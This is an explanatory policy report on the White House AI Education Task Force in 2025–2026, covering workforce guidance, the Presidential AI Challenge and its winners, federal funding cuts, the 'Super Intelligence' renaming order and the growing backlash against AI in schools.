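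### Labor Department guidance and apprenticeships

On August 12, 2025, the Labor, Commerce and Education departments published *America's Talent Strategy*, a plan for the whole job-training system in which AI is only one part. LeadingAge's *Administration Publishes Plan to Transform Workforce Development* lists the plan's five pillars as industry-driven strategies, worker mobility, integrated systems, accountability, and flexibility and innovation. The departments declare that the "college-for-all approach" has failed and propose AI-powered tools and skills tests to help workers advance without relying on degrees.

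The department's guidance on training funds came two weeks later, on August 26, five days after the April order's deadline. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Encouraging the Use of Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Funding* (2025) explained how AI training could fit into programmes that states and local boards already ran. Local youth programmes, for instance, must spend at least 20 percent of their money on work experience, and the department encouraged them to find placements in jobs that use AI. Governors can hold back up to 15 percent of their states' allotments for statewide projects, which could include trials of AI courses. The suggestions are optional, and the guidance has no expiry date.

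In February 2026 the department expanded a short list in that guidance into a voluntary AI literacy framework. It cited the April order, the AI Action Plan and the Talent Strategy as background, and sent the framework to state education agencies as well as job centres (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026). *U.S. Department of Labor Issues Framework for AI Literacy*, by the lawyer Brandon Girdley, lists the five content areas as understanding how AI works, exploring its uses, directing it effectively, evaluating what it produces and using it responsibly.

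Two months later, the Education Department adopted a different definition of AI literacy, which includes "durable skills, civic awareness and future ready attitudes". Bailey complained that such phrases have no settled meaning. The Labor Department's list is easier to turn into a course, though it leaves out most of the social questions. Both secretaries sit on the Task Force, which would have been an obvious place to agree on a shared definition.

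The most measurable target is for apprenticeships. NAWDP's *New Federal Plan Highlights Framework for Building the Future Workforce* gives the Talent Strategy's goal as more than one million active apprentices. At the September meeting, Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer called it one million "new active apprentices", which sounds like a much higher target. *Labor Cut $100 Million of Apprenticeship Red Tape* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the system was training more than 700,000 people in November 2026, still up to 300,000 short of one million active apprentices under the Talent Strategy's wording.

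That month the department also dropped affirmative action requirements for apprenticeship programmes, a change it said would save $100 million a year. This fits the AI Action Plan's aim of making programmes easier for employers to run. The April order had required specific goals for AI-related occupations, but the target of one million covers every trade, from nursing to pipefitting, so it doesn't measure whether apprenticeships in AI-related occupations are growing.

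### The Task Force's meetings in September and December

At the September 4 meeting, officials presented schooling as part of the same effort as energy, deregulation and competition with China. Melania Trump, who hosted it, named three priorities for American leadership in AI: infrastructure and energy, national security, and talent. She cited the Presidential Challenge as her example of building talent. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said the United States would lead the world in AI, "period, full stop, not China", and that young people had to be ready "to win that race".

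Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the country would not win unless it could "massively grow our electricity production". He then called education perhaps the most important use of AI, and a way to fix the failings of American schools. Sacks credited Trump with removing "hundreds of pages" of regulation on AI and chip companies, then spoke about children. McMahon described her department's letter and grant priority, and said she would visit Alpha School in Texas to see AI in use.

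The three invited speakers came from Google, IBM and Code.org. Representatives of parents' groups attended but did not speak, and no working teacher spoke.

The third meeting, on December 11, had a different mix of guests. The White House invited an official from Ohio's education department, the head of MagicSchool and Tina Descovich, co-founder of the parental rights group Moms for Liberty (White House, 2025). Descovich agreed that the United States must lead in AI but warned that AI "can and will be exponentially more harmful" to children than smartphones and social media had been.

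In *AI In Education Task Force Meeting Remarks*, Descovich compared AI to a powerful drug and said companies should have to prove that products for children are safe and effective. She also wanted parental controls, penalties for misusing children's data, and a requirement that vendors pay for research into the long-term effects on development. Her group supports the administration, so her criticism is harder to dismiss as partisan. But the Education Department's grant priority, finished four months later, included no federal rule on any of these points.

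On the day of the meeting, Trump also signed an order against state AI laws, which AI.gov lists in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI". In the order, he told advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, but not state protections for children's safety.

That exception matters to schools because the Education Department has left safeguards to states and districts. By late April 2026, Bailey had counted 12 state bills that year responding to concerns about digital tools replacing teachers. A limit on classroom software may not count as a child-safety law.

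### Would AI lessons help the country compete?

The officials' argument has a timing problem. A student who was a high school senior in 2025–26 could already be working, but one who started ninth grade in autumn 2025 will finish high school in 2029 and a four-year degree in 2033 at the earliest. A child who started kindergarten that autumn will finish high school in 2038. Lessons for young children may be worthwhile, but they can do very little for a race that officials describe as under way now. Training for adults and older students fits the argument better, and most of the AI Action Plan's skills proposals are for that kind of training.

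The tools will also change before most of these pupils start work. Bailey thought the grant priority already suited an earlier generation of chatbots better than AI agents, which can work for hours on their own. That strengthens Wilson's case for teaching children the underlying ideas rather than how to use a particular product.

Sacks told the September meeting that AI would not take everyone's work, but that people might lose their jobs to someone who used it better. If so, training would help the people who get it but wouldn't necessarily create more jobs, since a trained applicant may get a job that another applicant would have got. The gain for the country would have to come from higher productivity, which Sacks predicted without giving figures.

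No study can yet show how AI lessons begun in 2025 affected careers, because nearly all the pupils are still in education. For adults, it is still unsettled whether retraining works. Fain (2026) reported in *No-Regrets Bets* on an Anthropic review of research into whether retraining can meet the need, and on a proposal by the workforce specialist Rachel Lipson to help people early in their careers even if AI's effect on jobs proves limited. Her case is more modest than the one about global dominance, and easier to defend because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

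Better data would help settle the matter. In December 2026 a separate panel, convened by the Special Competitive Studies Project and NVIDIA, published 19 recommendations on AI and work. They cover labour data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). The administration had proposed its research hub on the same subject 16 months earlier, to measure how AI affects jobs. Finding out whether AI training helps people would also require comparing those who took it with similar people who did not.

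## Contest results, funding and the change to "Super Intelligence", 2026

The first Presidential Challenge is the Task Force's most visible completed project. Melania Trump launched it in August 2025 as "the first step in preparing our next generation" for AI, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches Nationwide Presidential AI Challenge*. She presented the national awards on June 9, 2026. If the Task Force took its full 90 days to plan the contest, the contest finished about six weeks before the deadline in the April 2025 order.

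### How the first contest worked

The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE), part of the Energy Department, published the contest rules. Students could enter a written proposal for using AI on a problem in their community (Track I) or build something that used AI to address one (Track II). Teachers had a separate track for new ways to teach AI concepts or use AI in the classroom.

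Elementary pupils entered as groups or classrooms led by an adult. Middle and high-school teams had one to four students and a supervising adult, and teachers worked in teams of up to three. All students needed a parent's permission. Anyone eligible could submit a project and receive a certificate, but only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents could compete for prizes.

Each entry included an explanation of at least 500 words. Track II teams were asked how they had checked the accuracy of anything AI produced and how the project had deepened their understanding of responsible use. At least three judges scored each eligible entry. State champions then presented their work online in five regions, and the White House chose which regional champions to invite to Washington.

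National champions in middle school, high school and the teachers' track won $10,000 per team member, and elementary winners won $10,000 for their school or community group. Under those rules, the eight winning teams would have received $120,000 in total, plus gift cards and cloud computing credits.

The rules also connect the contest to the AI Action Plan. They describe faster AI innovation, one of the plan's three pillars, as "dependent on early training" in using AI responsibly.

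### Entries and winners

By December 2025, over 5,000 students and 1,000 educators had registered. The White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Honors America’s Next Generation of Top AI Talent* puts the final total at more than 20,000 students, from every state and from 49 military schools in ten countries. Kratsios said they had produced more than 2,500 projects, according to UPI's *Melania Trump hosts AI Challenge Awards for educators, students*.

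Those two figures work out to about eight students per project, twice the limit for a middle or high school team. Either whole elementary classrooms made up a large part of the 20,000, or the total includes students who signed up but never submitted anything.

Even 20,000 is only about one in 2,450 of the roughly 49 million pupils in public schools, and the true share is lower because private and home-schooled pupils could also enter. Some parts of the contest also had little competition. The rules allowed up to 354 state titles for students, and there were only about seven student projects for each possible title.

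The eight national champions were:

| Category | Project | Home of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary, Track I | An app that guides students through homework | Alcoa, Tennessee |
| Elementary, Track II | A chatbot that gives advice on bullying | Aldie, Virginia |
| Middle school, Track I | An app that helps people repair things | Sammamish, Washington |
| Middle school, Track II | A tool that finds run-down areas in street photographs | Jacksonville, Florida |
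| High school, Track I | A tool that helps investigators identify hotel rooms in evidence images | Drexel Hill, Pennsylvania |
| High school, Track II | A low-cost navigation aid for visually impaired people | Sewickley, Pennsylvania |
| Teachers, teaching AI | A lesson in which pupils train AI to identify insects | Star, North Carolina |
| Teachers, using AI | A biology module on protein structures and drug-like molecules | Cherry Hill, New Jersey |

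Karim Meghji, who runs CodeAI (formerly Code.org), was glad that the contest had got students "to actually start doing something". But he wondered whether they had learned the underlying ideas, and compared the contest to throwing rocks in the air without reading a physics book. Lisa O'Masta, chief executive of Learning.com, liked that the winners were builders rather than users of a tool. Many of the projects dealt with sensitive subjects, though, and she doubted that all the winners had thought through privacy, bias and human oversight (Langreo and Prothero, 2026, *White House Honors AI Challenge Winners as Tech Backlash Grows*). Both organisations sell or supply the kind of lessons they thought were missing. Their worry is still reasonable, because although the rules asked teams about responsible use, a 500-word answer is weak evidence of what a ten-year-old understood.

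When the contest began, Jeremy Roschelle of the education nonprofit Digital Promise had raised a more basic limit, which is that a voluntary competition mostly attracts people who are already interested. Anyone who wants every student and teacher to reach a certain level of AI literacy "can't do that through a challenge", he said in *Melania Trump Issues an AI Challenge for Students* (Prothero and Langreo, 2025). He thought that would take teacher training and some kind of curriculum.

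### The insect project

One winning entry came close to the foundational teaching that Meghji wanted. Carrie Robledo, a second-grade teacher at Star Elementary School in North Carolina, had her pupils train AI models to recognise insects. They used Teachable Machine, a free Google tool that lets people sort pictures into labelled groups and train a model to tell the groups apart.

The pupils then looked at the model's mistakes and improved the pictures they had trained it on, according to the NSF. This taught them that a model learns patterns from examples, that it can be wrong, and that better examples can make it more accurate. Seven-year-olds can understand this without writing code, and these lessons will still apply after today's chatbots are obsolete.

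Robledo's project also had federal help. The NSF spent close to $1 million on 40 supplements to existing grants, averaging just under $25,000 each. The researchers who held the grants recruited and mentored teams, and the money paid for expenses such as equipment, software and travel. North Carolina State University sponsored Robledo's team.

The NSF lists 17 supported teams at state level, but only Robledo's among the regional and national winners. Her success is an example of what a good teacher can do with some university support. The NSF published no comparison with teams that went without the supplements, so her result doesn't establish that the supplements improved teaching in general.

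### Staff and research cuts

The NSF's $1 million for the contest followed much larger cuts. In February 2025 the administration cancelled more than $900 million in Education Department contracts, many of them from the department's research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences. Prothero and Langreo reported that in May it terminated more than 400 federal grants for STEM education in schools and universities.

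The department announced in March 2025 that it was cutting its staff from 4,133 to about 2,183. The cuts included everyone in the Office of Educational Technology.

Congress resisted Trump's budget cuts more than his staff cuts. For fiscal year 2026, he asked it to cut the NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but it provided $8.75 billion. He requested $66.7 billion for the Education Department, and Congress provided about $79 billion. Most of the funding survived, as it had for the programmes he tried to eliminate in his first term, but the appropriations did not by themselves restore cancelled grants or bring back employees who had left.

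In November 2025 the Education Department signed agreements that gave the Labor Department a larger part in running federal programmes for schools and colleges. McMahon presented them as a way to break up the federal bureaucracy and return education to the states. The agreements will probably make AI education focus more on jobs, which already dominated the April order.

The White House has defended the cuts to grants and contracts as necessary to align federal programmes with its priorities, such as ending diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives. That explains why it objected to some projects. But the administration is encouraging thousands of schools to try AI after cutting much of the research that could have shown what worked, and its defence doesn't address how anyone will learn from their experience. Robin Lake, who directs the Center on Reinventing Public Education at Arizona State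 University, raised this concern, although she supports bolder use of AI in schools and welcomed the contest. "How will we learn from communities that are doing this experimentation?" she asked.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations and then polled his followers on Truth Social. More than 50,000 people voted, and 65 percent preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence", Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

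The new name applies to letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change existing regulations, contracts, grants or archives, according to the Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The Education Department's AI grant priority, which took effect in May, therefore probably keeps its wording. Laws also still refer to artificial intelligence, since only Congress can amend them. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition to Congress and advise whether it should replace the existing one.

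In the meantime, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal meaning as AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. This definition includes the insect classifier in Robledo's classroom. In the technology industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds.

The White House argues that the old name understates what the most advanced systems can do, and those systems have improved greatly. But calling a simple image classifier "super" makes it harder to teach AI literacy, which includes knowing what a particular system does well and badly.

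The White House has applied the new name to the Task Force's work. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the home page of its SI.gov website, lists a "White House Task Force SI Education" and a "Presidential SI Challenge". The Pledge to America's Youth keeps its name, which never included "AI". The change of name does not amend the April 2025 order, which sets the Task Force's membership and duties.

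### The 2027 Challenge and the school seal

The first lady announced the second contest in October under its new name, as the International Business Times UK reported in *Donald Trump's Push To Replace 'Artificial Intelligence' Reaches Melania's 2027 Student Competition* (2026). Teams will again apply the technology to problems in their communities.

The main addition is an award for whole schools, the First Lady Seal of SI Readiness, which they can earn by completing a series of milestones. Schools have until December 18, 2026 to sign up and until April 30, 2027 to finish, according to Giella (2026), in *Melania Trump details "super intelligence" initiative for American students*. The award partly addresses Roschelle's objection, because a school's preparations could reach pupils who would never enter a contest. Their reach will depend on how demanding the milestones are and whether anyone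 checks the results.

The NSF offered supplements for the second contest on October 27. As before, only researchers with existing grants can apply. They must hold NSF awards for AI-related education projects or for a programme of hands-on training in new technologies. A school without a link to one of these projects has to find its own help.

Melania Trump is enthusiastic about AI but has also expressed some caution. She said on Fox Business in November that she used AI for research but that "we need to be vigilant and not believe everything" it produces.

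### Confusion over the name

By early December, agencies were still mixing "AI" and "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that officials were mostly complying with the change. But a State Department page called a supply chain initiative its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

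States don't have to follow the order. Governor Gavin Newsom of California told state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence." Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would also keep the old term, except for systems close to superintelligence in the usual sense. A teacher in California may therefore see the same technology called AI in state guidance and SI in an invitation to a federal contest.

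### Two groups with similar names

The new vocabulary has also made the Task Force easier to confuse with the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

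The Force deals with the risks of advanced AI, not schools. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), began work under a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In late November it was considering how AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure should share information about safety incidents and AI-powered cyberattacks (THE Journal, 2026, *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting*).

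Even journalists can confuse these groups. Giella credited Clayton's group with new guidance on corporate compliance that appears to have come from a Justice Department task force with nearly the same name.

The Force continued a shift towards security that Trump had begun with Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order made it policy to work with companies to protect government and private computer systems and to guard American technology against theft. One of its first instructions gave a committee 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems. The White House text still contains praise of the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers.

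In 2026 the administration's main new AI policies dealt with hacking, theft and dangerous behaviour by AI systems, subjects far from the Task Force's work.

### Is the Task Force still meeting?

The Task Force's last publicly reported meeting appears to have been on December 11, 2025. Its agencies have continued the contest, grants and training guidance since then, so the work doesn't seem to depend on formal meetings.

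The online classroom resources that the April order required were due in December 2025, if the Pledge of June 2025 counts as the Task Force's first partnership. In January 2026, the White House page on the Task Force still listed more information about the resources as "coming soon".

Task Force members serve because of the offices they hold, so the membership changes whenever someone leaves one of those posts. Kratsios, the chair, spoke at the June awards, and Wright and Rollins attended as the energy and agriculture secretaries. Brian Stone was still performing the duties of NSF director that month. McMahon holds the education seat.

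### Schools' use of AI and the backlash

The EdWeek Research Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 499 teachers, principals and district leaders in December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly 80 percent said high-school students in their district were already getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly, and 73 percent said the same of grades 6 to 8.

These figures are weak evidence about the Task Force's influence. The survey took place less than nine months after the April order and before the Education Department had finished its grant priority. An educator could also answer yes if a district offered one short lesson to some of its students. The vagueness of "lessons" is a bigger problem than the margin of error, which is at least four percentage points with 499 respondents.

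Concern about AI has grown in both parties. Langreo and Prothero reported that Republican Senator Tommy Tuberville and Democratic Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate how AI in schools affects achievement, teacher training and special education. An investigation could supply some of the evidence Lake wanted. Utah, a Republican state, banned the use of AI for grading and for "essential decisions" about students.

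In May 2026 the surgeon general's office warned that using chatbots for companionship was harming young people. A month later, the White House honoured the bullying-prevention chatbot, which offers pupils a "safe space" to describe what has happened and get advice. The app has a narrower purpose than a companion chatbot, and its young designers meant well. But a bullied child may confide in it instead of an adult, so it needs safety testing that a school contest can't provide.

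The first lady's vision for AI in education goes well beyond the contest. At a White House summit in March, she described a humanoid robot called Plato that could teach children at home and adapt to their pace and "even emotional state". She presented it as a way to strengthen critical thinking and independent reasoning.

Supporters of wider adoption argue that students will need AI at work whether or not schools teach it. "The workforce of today is here," said Tracy Weeks of Instructure, the company behind the Canvas learning platform, who supports the first lady's programme. McMahon made a similar case when the contest began, telling the Task Force that AI was "not one of those things to be afraid of". Most schools had made only modest use of AI, and Lake instead hoped that national encouragement would lead them to try it on long-standing problems in education.

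Weeks's company sells software to schools, so it has an interest in more of them using AI. But she acknowledged an "education paradox" in which districts want to prepare children for AI while limiting their screen time and keeping them safe. These aims may sometimes be compatible, since pupils in Robledo's lesson can hunt for insects and sort pictures without talking to a chatbot.
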